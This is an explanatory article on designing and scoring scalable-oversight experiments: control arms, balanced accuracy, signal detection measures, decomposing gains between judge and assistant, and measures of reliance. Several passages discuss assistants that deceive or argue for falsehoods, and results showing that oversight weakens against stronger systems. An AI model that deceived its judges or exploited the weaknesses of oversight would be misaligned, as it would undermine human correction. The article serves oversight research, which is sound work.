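# How to tell a better judge from a better model in AI oversight experiments

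## The question and the parts of an oversight experiment

Oversight experiments in AI safety research test whether a person or a weaker AI model can correctly judge the work of a stronger model, usually with help from another AI system. Researchers tend to report a single figure, the share of verdicts the judge got right. That figure can go up for several reasons, only one of which is that the judge got better at judging.

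In a hypothetical example, a non-lawyer reads an AI model's answers to legal questions and approves or rejects each one. On her own, she gets 60 out of 100 verdicts right. When a second AI system comments on each answer before she decides, she gets 75 right.

She may really judge better now. Perhaps the second AI pointed out that an answer ignored a filing deadline, and she checked the point, found it was right, and rejected an answer she would otherwise have approved. But the second AI may itself be right about 75% of legal questions, in which case she could score 75 by repeating its opinion every time, without reading the answers. Or the answers may have changed between the two rounds. A judge who approves everything scores exactly the share of answers that are correct, so if she did that, and the first batch held 60 correct answers and the second held 75, her score would rise by fifteen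 points. The second AI may also have quoted a statute she had never seen, in which case she lacked a document that a search engine might have found for her.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran an experiment quite close to this. They gave 192 people from an online recruitment platform four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The participants answered alone first, then questioned a language model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model scored 75% when asked the same questions directly, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

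### Scalable oversight and its vocabulary

Developers train today's chat models partly on verdicts like the non-lawyer's. Raters mark answers as good or bad, and training pushes the model towards whatever they approved. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Scalable oversight* is the search for kinds of supervision that keep working when raters no longer can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) focuses on training, with the aim of finding procedures in which ever more capable AI helps humans give accurate feedback to systems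 that surpass them. An experiment tests such a procedure in advance, on questions where the researchers already have the answers.

Five terms describe the parts of an oversight experiment. The *policy model* is the model whose answers are being judged, here the model that wrote the legal answers. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that gives the final verdict. An *assistant* is any model that helps the judge, whether as critic, adviser, debater or fact-checker. It may be the policy model itself, as when Recchia's participants questioned the system whose answers they had to assess. The *protocol* is the rules for who tells the judge what before the verdict. The *held-out ground truth* is the researchers' set of correct labels, which neither the judge nor the assistant sees before the verdict.

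Two protocols are very common. In *consultancy*, one assistant argues to the judge for one answer. In *debate*, two assistants argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers.

The judge can be a language model instead of a person. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as stand-ins for people, which let them run nine tasks and about five million model calls, a scale that would be far too expensive with human judges. However, a result about a weak model may not hold for a person.

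### Freezing the answers

The changed answers are the easiest explanation for the non-lawyer's gain to rule out. Before any judging starts, the researchers have the policy model answer every question once, store the answers, and label each one right or wrong. They then give the same answers to every group of judges. Each group is an *arm* of the experiment and gets its own kind of help, which is the only thing that differs between arms. The researchers score the judges' verdicts against the labels. Since every arm has the same share of correct answers, a judge who approves everything gets the same score in all of them.

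Bowman and colleagues took their labels from the answer keys of existing test sets, a cheaper substitute for the human experts called for in the original plan for such experiments. Recchia and colleagues had specialists verify the answers to their questions. For programming problems, test cases can supply the labels.

Keeping a model fixed during an experiment does not keep its answers fixed. Bowman and colleagues did not let anyone retrain their model during the experiment, but participants chatted with it freely, so its answers could differ from one person to the next. In the experiment with law, medicine and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues found 72 conversations after which the participant answered correctly although the model had given the wrong answer when asked beforehand. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the chat and never clearly contradicted itself,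 so the participant had no error to catch. For their second study, the researchers replaced the open conversation with a fixed written answer shown to everyone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made a similar comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model, the judge, labels it correct or incorrect. In the consultancy arm, the judge reads the proposer's defence of its solution. In the debate arm, the judge also hears from a critic, who may agree or disagree with the solution. Both arms use the same answer-generation step, so the difference between them is the critic. The critic commits to "agree" or "disagree" before the speeches begin, so the researchers can also score the critic without the judge.

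### The arms an experiment needs

Freezing the answers leaves the other rival explanations standing. Each of them needs its own arm.

| Arm | What happens | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge sees the question and the stored answer | The answers were easy to judge anyway |
| Judge with the same evidence but no argument | The judge also gets the documents or passages that the assistant draws on | The judge merely lacked a document |
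| Assistant alone | The researchers take the assistant's own verdict as final | The judge copied a more accurate assistant |
| Judge with assistant | The full protocol runs | None by itself; the other three give it its meaning |

Experimenters most easily forget the second arm. Kenton and colleagues have a version of it for their reading tasks, where the assistants can see an article and the judge normally cannot. In one baseline the judge answers without the article, and in another it answers with the whole article. Giving the judge the whole article is slightly different from giving it only the passages that the assistants quoted. A weak judge may get lost in a long article but do fine with three well-chosen paragraphs, and an assistant that chooses those paragraphs has helped the judge. To measure the effect of argument alone, an experiment would need an arm where the judge sees the quoted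 passages without the speeches around them.

Two studies included people who got evidence but no AI opinion. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched each question online for about twenty minutes. One group first read a language model's answer and reasoning, and scored 74%. Another got the same plus a list of AI-written research questions, and scored 73%. Ten more people, who had web search but no AI help, also scored 73%. This is only a hint, because the group was very small and the researchers recruited it outside the randomised comparison. But it suggests that an experiment without such a group could have credited the AI with what the search engine did. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result for people checking facts in AI output. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, confidence and explanation,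 and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

An assistant-alone arm can show that a large gain over unaided humans is almost no gain over the assistant. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, only 0.6 points above the 37.7% the model scored alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase could not be distinguished from chance.

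Outscoring the assistant also doesn't show that a judge can evaluate arguments. A judge can answer the questions they know and accept the assistant's answer on the rest. If the two know different things, this strategy will make the pair outscore either one alone, without the judge evaluating any arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that it produced part of the gains in earlier work with exam questions.

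### The objection that help is the point

One objection to subtracting the assistant's contribution from the judge's score is that oversight research aims to use the assistant's ability. A pathologist's score, for example, includes the benefit of the microscope. Similarly, if a non-lawyer with an AI system judges legal answers correctly, it may not matter which of them supplied the legal knowledge. Bowman and colleagues take roughly this view of their own design. In their view, a human–model team that can use the model's knowledge to perform reliably is already a valuable solution for some purposes, and developers could use the team's output to improve the model.

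The objection is right that a system that gives more accurate verdicts is worth having. But a gain from copying the assistant lasts only while the assistant is right and honest, and oversight exists for the cases where the assistant is wrong or dishonest.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports data on the first of these conditions. The study collected human answers to 3,957 questions related to safety work, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, and took the most common answer among three raters. In one arm a model, Gemini, broke each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of. Human accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, human accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini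 had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the rater started, which may explain much of the lower accuracy with help. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

Out of every hundred questions, these figures work out to about seven more right answers where Gemini was right and five fewer where it was wrong. The net gain of two depends on Gemini's accuracy, which was about 63%. If that accuracy fell below roughly 56% and the raters' habits stayed the same, the help would reduce the number of right answers. Raters might well change their habits if they noticed more mistakes, but the help seems to have made mistakes harder to notice.

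The second condition is honesty, and an ordinary accuracy score measures little of it when every assistant in the experiment is trying to be helpful. In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Fabien Roger's main question was a related one. He asked whether AI systems that know the right answer more often than people do would still do best by arguing for what they believe once training rewards them for being as convincing as possible. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes to score protocols by how far they favour truth-telling over deception. A judge who copies would do badly on this score because they would reward a lie as readily as the truth.

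There is also little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between players of unequal strength, rated on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in the other three games, and these rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. These results come from games and a theoretical model, so the exact percentages matter less than the downward trend.

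### Two things that can improve

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. An experiment can show that a judge-plus-assistant *system* has become more accurate. The fair comparison is then with the better of its two members working alone, as Shi and colleagues recommend. Or it can show that the *judge* has become more accurate, meaning that the judge would now do better on fresh answers without the assistant. Testing this second claim takes another round of judging, without help, after the protocol has ended, which none of the four arms in the table includes. A protocol can succeed on the first claim and fail on the second, which would be acceptable for many uses as long as nobody describes the result as a better judge.

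The assistant's mistakes are another source of confusion. Many of these experiments use *sandwiching*, which means choosing tasks where the model is better than the judge but worse than an expert. Researchers hope the model's wrong answers will resemble alignment failures, where the model could have given the right answer but didn't. Researchers planning such experiments in 2022 warned that many apparent alignment failures would mostly be capability gaps, where the model didn't know the answer. They saw a related problem in using a weaker model as the judge instead of a human. If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply hand over every task to the stronger one without attempting oversight.

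An honest mistake may also be easier to catch than a deliberate one. Many of the participants who overruled the model in the first study by Recchia and colleagues did so after getting it to contradict itself, but the researchers doubt that this would work on a competently deceptive model. Some designs therefore create the conflict deliberately by making an assistant defend a wrong answer. Debate usually does this with one of its two assistants. In the standard form of consultancy, researchers assign the assistant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always copies its answer scores 50%, no better than guessing.

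## Measures that separate the judge's accuracy from the quality of the answers

The same verdicts can score better than a coin toss, the same or worse, depending on the measure. If 75% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate, although she has not distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Her balanced accuracy, the average of her accuracy on right answers and her accuracy on wrong ones, is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. Her macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of verdict, is about 0.43, slightly worse than a coin toss would get on the same answers.

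### What goes into accuracy

When a judge approves or rejects answers, three numbers fix her accuracy. Answer quality, written π, is the share of the judged answers that are correct. T is the share of right answers that she approves. F, the false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong answers that she approves. A share π of the answers are right and she approves T of those, which gives πT correct verdicts. The other 1 − π are wrong and she rejects 1 − F of those. Adding the two gives

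accuracy = πT + (1 − π)(1 − F)

For the judge who approves everything, T and F are both 1, and the formula shrinks to π.

Suppose a judge with some ability approves 80% of right answers (T) and 40% of wrong ones (F). Her accuracy is 72% in a batch where 60% of the answers are correct, and 78% in a batch where 90% are correct. Each percentage-point increase in correct answers changes her accuracy by T + F − 1 points, which here is 0.2. For a stricter judge, who approves 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, T + F − 1 is negative, and her accuracy drops from 68% to 62% between the same two batches. A researcher who swapped in a better policy model could therefore report that the first judge had improved and the second had got worse, when neither had changed.

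### Balanced accuracy and discrimination

The simplest repair is to keep T and F and drop π. *Discrimination* is T − F, how much more often the judge approves right answers than wrong ones. Statisticians also call it Youden's J. *Balanced accuracy* holds the same information on a more familiar scale:

balanced accuracy = (T + (1 − F)) / 2 = (1 + (T − F)) / 2

A judge who approves everything or rejects everything has a discrimination of zero. The judge with T = 0.80 and F = 0.40 has a discrimination of 0.40 and a balanced accuracy of 70%, whichever batch she gets.

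*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care about T − F when verdicts are used to compare policy models. A judge approves a share πT + (1 − π)F of the answers. If one model's answers are correct ten points more often than another's, their approval rates differ by ten points times T − F. When T − F is 0.40, the difference is four points. When T − F is zero, the judge would approve all models' answers at the same rate.

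Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of right answers, but it does depend on how hard the answers are to judge. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses the term *prevalence invariance* for a measure that doesn't change when a researcher multiplies the number of items in one class. This guarantee only covers adding more of the same items. If a better policy model makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot, F goes up and balanced accuracy goes down, again with no change in the judge.

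The measure also gives equal weight to the two error rates, which may not suit the purpose. In an example that Collot and colleagues analyse, two AI judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other outputs. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. Balanced accuracy favours the first judge, 81% to 75%, and Collot and colleagues consider that the correct choice for comparing models. But the first judge also raised 133 false alarms against the second's 69, and a company that pays someone to check every alarm might reasonably prefer the second. In training, wrong approvals probably do more harm than wrong rejections. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer teaches the policy model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds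 a reward. Papers should therefore report T and F alongside any average of them.

### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of verdict. The F1 score for "correct" is twice the number of right answers the judge approved, divided by the number of answers she approved plus the number that were right. The F1 score for "incorrect" uses the same formula, with rejections in place of approvals and wrong answers in place of right ones. For the judge who approves all of 100 answers, 75 of them right, the first score is 150/175, or 0.86, and the second is 0, so her macro-F1 is 0.43.

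This measure penalises a judge who always gives the same verdict, which is why Elasky and colleagues report it instead of accuracy. But it still depends on π, because the number of answers the judge approves depends on how many answers are right. In the table, the judge stays at T = 0.80 and F = 0.40, and only the answers change.

| Share of answers correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of a judge who approves everything |
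|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 78% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

As the answers improve, the competent judge's accuracy goes up and her macro-F1 goes down, while the macro-F1 of the judge who approves everything goes up. The ranking of two judges can also flip. In the safety example from Collot and colleagues, the second judge has the higher macro-F1, 0.71 to 0.68. If half the outputs had been violations and both judges had kept their error rates, the first judge would have had the higher macro-F1, about 0.81 to 0.74.

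Macro-F1 can therefore compare protocols fairly when every arm judges the same answers, but it is misleading when the answers differ between arms or papers. Opitz found that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas. One is the average of F1 scores described here, and the other averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same verdicts.

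### Better eyesight or a stricter habit

Balanced accuracy can also rise because the judge became stricter or more lenient. *Signal detection theory* separates such a shift from an improvement in the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it as a framework for human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, using it to distinguish how well people can detect errors from how readily they report them.

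The theory assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how good it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge approves whatever lies above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, both follow from the two approval rates:

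d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(T) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The judge is lenient if c is negative and strict if c is positive.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of 1.1 and a criterion of −1.1. The researchers then add a line to her instructions warning that the policy model makes a lot of mistakes, and she starts approving 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Her d′ is still 1.1, but her criterion has moved to −0.3. Her balanced accuracy has risen from 62% to 70%, while her plain accuracy, if 75% of the answers are correct, has fallen from about 78% to 75%. Rejecting more wrong answers may be useful, but an AI critic that had the same effect as the warning would not have made her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

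Researchers can test whether this model fits their judges. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise AI-written texts, changed the order of the two answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Both changes should shift the criterion without changing the sensitivity. An oversight experiment could similarly tell groups of judges different things about the policy model's accuracy.

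The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A judge who approves everything has T = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count of approvals and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people guessing whether their teammates are AI. If a judge approves all of 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the corrected rates are 75.5/76 and 25.5/26, and d′ comes out at about 0.4. The true value is zero, because this judge never discriminates. The difference comes from the correction, which pulls the rate for the smaller group further away from 1. With 50 answers of each kind, d′ would have been zero.

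A less obvious problem is that d′ assumes the impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three language models answering factual questions, treating the probability each model gave its own answer as its impression. If the spreads were equal, a plot of z(T) against z(F) at different thresholds would have a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. The models were rating their own answers, so these figures may not carry over to judges rating another model's answers. But suppose the slope for a judge is 0.6, and she approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.1. If she becomes stricter and approves only 10% of wrong answers, she will approve 59% of right ones, and her d′ will rise to 1.5, even though d′ is meant to be unaffected by strictness.

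Researchers can fix this by asking judges how confident they are instead of asking only for approval or rejection. Each confidence level works as a separate threshold and gives its own pair of T and F. From these pairs, researchers can compute the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC does not require assuming normal curves. Researchers can also compute d_a, a version of d′ that divides the distance by an average of the two unequal spreads.

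None of these measures shows how the judge tells answers apart. She may have followed the argument, or she may have noticed that right answers tend to be better written. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that an AI judge of reasoning about images can have any level of accuracy even when its verdicts do not depend on the relevant content of the image.

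### Splitting a gain between the assistant and the judge

Many oversight experiments have the judge pick one of two answers after hearing from an assistant. What varies there is often the assistant's accuracy. Let p be the share of questions on which the assistant is right, a₁ the judge's accuracy on those questions, and a₀ her accuracy on the questions where the assistant is wrong. Her overall accuracy A is then

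A = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

With two possible answers, a₁ is how often the judge ends up agreeing with the assistant when it is right, and a₀ is how often she disagrees with it when it is wrong. The formula for approving and rejecting is the special case where the assistant always vouches for the judged answer, so p = π, a₁ = T and a₀ = 1 − F.

Suppose a judge is correct 95% of the time when the assistant is right (a₁ = 0.95) and 30% of the time when it is wrong (a₀ = 0.30). With an assistant that is right 70% of the time, her accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 75.5%. With one that is right 85% of the time, it is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 85.25%. Her accuracy rises by almost ten points even though she treats right and wrong advice exactly as she did before.

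With the first assistant, the judge and assistant together were 5.5 points more accurate than the assistant alone, but with the second the gain was only a quarter of a point. The judge adds accuracy only while she corrects more wrong answers than she overturns right ones, which means (1 − p)·a₀ must be larger than p·(1 − a₁). If a₀ and a₁ stay the same, this holds until p reaches about 86%, above which the assistant would be more accurate alone.

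In a real experiment, p, a₁ and a₀ usually all change at once. Demographers met the same problem when comparing death rates. One country can have more deaths per head than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between the two causes, which *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) sets out in a history of such methods. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, which uses the method on survival rates, notes that it works for probabilities too. In an oversight experiment, the questions that the assistant gets right and the questions that it gets wrong take the place of the age groups:

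change in A = (mean a₁ − mean a₀)·Δp + [mean p·Δa₁ + (1 − mean p)·Δa₀]

Δ is the change between the two arms, and each mean is the midpoint of the two arms' values. The first term is the assistant part, and the terms in square brackets are the judge part. The two parts add up exactly to the whole change. In the example, the assistant part is (0.95 − 0.30) × 0.15, or 9.75 points, and the judge part is zero.

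Now suppose the judge also gets better at catching mistakes, so that a₀ rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while p rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Her accuracy goes from 75.5% to 88.25%, a gain of 12.75 points. The assistant part is (0.95 − 0.40) × 0.15, or 8.25 points. The judge part is 0.225 × 0.20, or 4.5 points.

Without the midpoints, the size of each part depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the assistant improves first, it accounts for 9.75 points and the judge for 3. If the judge improves first, she accounts for 6 points and the assistant for 6.75. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes this dependence for a related method in economics. The results differ because a better assistant leaves fewer mistakes for a sharper judge to catch. Kitagawa's midpoint formula splits this interaction equally between the two parts. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*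 describes a second version of her formula that keeps the interaction as a third term. In the example, that version gives 9.75 points for the assistant, 6 for the judge and −3 for the interaction. A paper can use either version as long as it says which one.

### What the judge part can hide

Jain and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate this split on real data. Their raters checked the facts in AI-written sentences. On 280 of these sentences, an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. Raters without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Other raters, who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict, reached 79.3% and 64.0%. Because p is 0.605 in both groups, the whole gain belongs to the judge part. It is 0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5, or about 5.8 points. The published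 totals give a smaller gain, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The formula reproduces the 73.3% but gives 67.4% for the unaided raters, so the unaided figures need some caution.

This does not show that the raters became better judges, because they had quotations that the unaided raters lacked. The split assigns every change at a fixed p to the judge part, whether the cause is skill, a new document or more time. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* applies Kitagawa's method to death counts and likewise warns that the split is arithmetic and does not identify a mechanism.

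The unaided raters also show why an experiment should compute a₁ and a₀ for the arm where the judge works alone. Those raters never saw the AI's output, but they still did ten points worse on the sentences that it got wrong, because those sentences were harder for everyone. With only the assisted arm, the whole gap between a₁ and a₀ would look like deference to the AI, even though part of it comes from the difficulty of the sentences.

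A new assistant can also change a₁ and a₀ without any change in the judge. A stronger model stops making crude mistakes but still makes subtle ones. Suppose the assistant that is right 85% of the time makes errors so plausible that the judge catches 10% of them instead of 30%. Her accuracy is then 82.25% instead of 85.25%. The formula gives 11.25 points to the assistant and *minus* 4.5 to the judge, even though her skills are the same and only her task has become harder. This is plausible, since Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that larger models write answers that are harder to critique.

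To find out whether the judge has changed, researchers need to hold the errors fixed. They can do this by storing a set of wrong answers and arguments from both assistants and showing it to judges from both arms. Comparing only the questions that both assistants got wrong is easier, but it is a weaker test because the assistants may argue for the same wrong answer with very different skill.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

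Even when the assistant's errors are held fixed, two judges can have the same a₀ for different reasons. Suppose that when the assistant is wrong, the first judge would have been right half the time on her own, but she gives up two in five of her right answers after hearing the assistant. The second would have been right only 30% of the time on his own, but he never gives up a right answer. If neither judge recovers from a mistake shared with the assistant, both have a₀ = 0.30, although the assistant lowered the first judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points and didn't change the second's.

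To tell them apart, the experiment has to record an answer before the advice arrives. Researchers in human–computer interaction have worked on this under the name *appropriate reliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on it and found that 20 of them asked people to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Ten of the experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

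*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of questions on which the judge switched to the right answer, counting only those where the judge started wrong and the assistant was right.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of questions on which the judge kept the right answer, out of those where the judge started right and the assistant was wrong.

A judge who copies every answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and these values are reversed for a judge who ignores the assistant. The first of the two judges above has an RSR of 0.60 and the second has 1. Neither measure means much alone, for the same reason that T means little without F. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, combines them by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The ratio is 1 for someone who copies everything, and about 1.9 for a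 judge who switches to right advice 75% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time.

Older measures don't account for whether the advice was right. The *switch fraction* is the share of disagreements in which the judge adopts the assistant's answer, and *weight of advice* is how far a numerical estimate moves towards the advised number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of how much people rely on AI, which doesn't show whether they should have. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't show this either. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can report high trust merely because the system agrees with them.

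RAIR and RSR count only questions on which the judge and the assistant initially disagree, a limitation that matters particularly for oversight. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, restricts its measures in this way because agreement does not clearly show reliance. If the judge and the assistant both start with the wrong answer, and the assistant's argument for it is so weak that the judge notices the flaw and changes her mind, the protocol has succeeded, but neither measure records it. An oversight experiment should report these cases separately.

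Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on AI after having to commit to a decision before seeing its advice. In practice a rater will often see the AI's comment together with the answer, so a two-stage experiment may make people look more independent than they would be at work. Researchers could check for this by adding a group that answers only once. They can still compute a₁ and a₀ for that group, but not RAIR or RSR.

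All of these measures describe the judge. The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measures the assistant's incentives, using the *agent score difference*, which is the difference between the assistant's score when it argues for the truth and its score when it argues for a falsehood.

### Calibration

Some experiments ask judges how likely an answer is to be correct. A judge is *calibrated* if, among the answers they give an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are. The usual measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

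Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge who gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct has a calibration error of zero if 75% of the answers are correct. If only 60% are correct, her error is 15 percentage points. So a judge's calibration, like her accuracy, can change with the quality of the answers even when she judges in the same way.

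Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. This point doesn't depend on Cacioli's example, which is weaker than it looks. In the example, calibration and sensitivity seem to rank two models differently. One version of Llama 3 had a lower calibration error than a Mistral model (0.089 against 0.112) but also a lower sensitivity (a d_a of 1.39 against 1.97). Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and only needs its threshold adjusted. However, Llama had the higher AUC (0.773 against 0.713), and Cacioli warns that the d_a figures for Mistral depend heavily on how the analysis groups the data.

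The assistant's calibration also matters because it can show where a human judge has something to add. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The score is more useful for finding such sentences than for showing to raters, who relied too much on the AI when the score appeared beside its verdict.

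### Questions and judges both vary

Suppose 40 judges each assess the same 50 answers and get 75% of the verdicts right. The verdicts are not independent, because some answers fool almost every judge and others fool none, so 40 verdicts on one answer provide much less information than 40 verdicts on different answers. The standard error of the 75% is therefore larger than the roughly one percentage point it would be if all 2,000 verdicts were independent.

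If the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8, times what it would be if the verdicts were independent, and the standard error is nearly three points. Recruiting 400 judges instead of 40 would hardly reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from having only 50 answers. The standard error also grows when a few careful or careless people supply many of the verdicts, because verdicts from the same person are correlated too.

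Comparing two arms on the same answers removes much of this noise, since a hard answer is hard in both arms. But the effect of a protocol can itself differ between answers. A critic may be excellent at finding arithmetic slips and useless on questions of law. A *mixed-effects* model handles this by giving each judge and each question its own offset:

log-odds of a right verdict = baseline + effect of the protocol + offset for this judge + offset for this question

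The model treats the judges and questions as samples from larger populations, so the uncertainty in the protocol's estimated effect accounts for how results might differ with new judges and new questions. Researchers can also let the protocol's effect vary by judge or question. Jain and colleagues used models of this kind, including one with an offset for each conversation when they compared human and AI accuracy. *Represented but misread* handles related items by resampling whole groups of texts that share a source, rather than single texts.

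A small change to the statistical model lets it estimate sensitivity and strictness directly. It predicts whether the judge *approves* an answer, rather than whether the verdict is right, using the z scale from signal detection theory. The researchers code right answers as +½ and wrong answers as −½. The coefficient on that code is d′, and the interaction between the code and the protocol is the change in d′ due to the protocol. The protocol's coefficient measures how much more lenient the judges became. The same analysis can therefore test whether judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones while including offsets for people and questions.

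When the judge is a language model, thousands of runs still come from one judge. They can show precisely how that model behaves with a given prompt, and a large set of questions can show how widely the result holds across tasks. A claim about weaker judges in general requires several different models, and the number of models limits how confident the claim can be.

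## People answering exam questions with a chat assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they answered about three quarters correctly, roughly ten percentage points more than the researchers could get from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts to find out where the gain came from and whether participants judged the model's work or mostly copied it.

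### Sandwiching and the static model

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra argued that researchers should practise on models that already know more than their users about some topic. Her example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of writing about illnesses and remedies. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might write. She hoped that closing the gap between what a model can do and what people can get out of it would teach researchers something about supervising models that are better than people at nearly everything.

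In a sandwiching experiment on health advice, people without medical training would prompt or train the model until they believed its advice was sound. Doctors would then check whether they were right. Before that check, the non-experts may not consult a doctor or a medical textbook, and Cotra agreed in the discussion under her post that no data from the experts should be used in training. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers try another method and start again. The eventual goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody can do the doctors' checking once models know more than doctors.

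One commenter doubted that this would be easy and compared the set-up to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what he wants and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter argued that people have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a lawyer would still usually end up with a much better contract.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, mainly by using a *static model*, which participants could talk to but not retrain or look inside. This makes the experiment much cheaper, but it changes whose performance the score measures. In the full version, the non-experts produce an improved model, which then has to do the task by itself. In the static version, they produce only their own answers, so the score measures a person using a model, and a high score could be due to either the person or the model.

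### Exam questions and five-minute stories

The researchers used two existing test sets, both with four options per question. MMLU draws on practice exams from high school to professional level. QuALITY asks about texts of around 5,000 words, such as science-fiction stories. An educated adult can answer QuALITY questions after reading the text for fifteen to thirty minutes, so the researchers allowed only five minutes to make competent readers non-experts. A comment under Cotra's post also suggests limiting reading time in this way.

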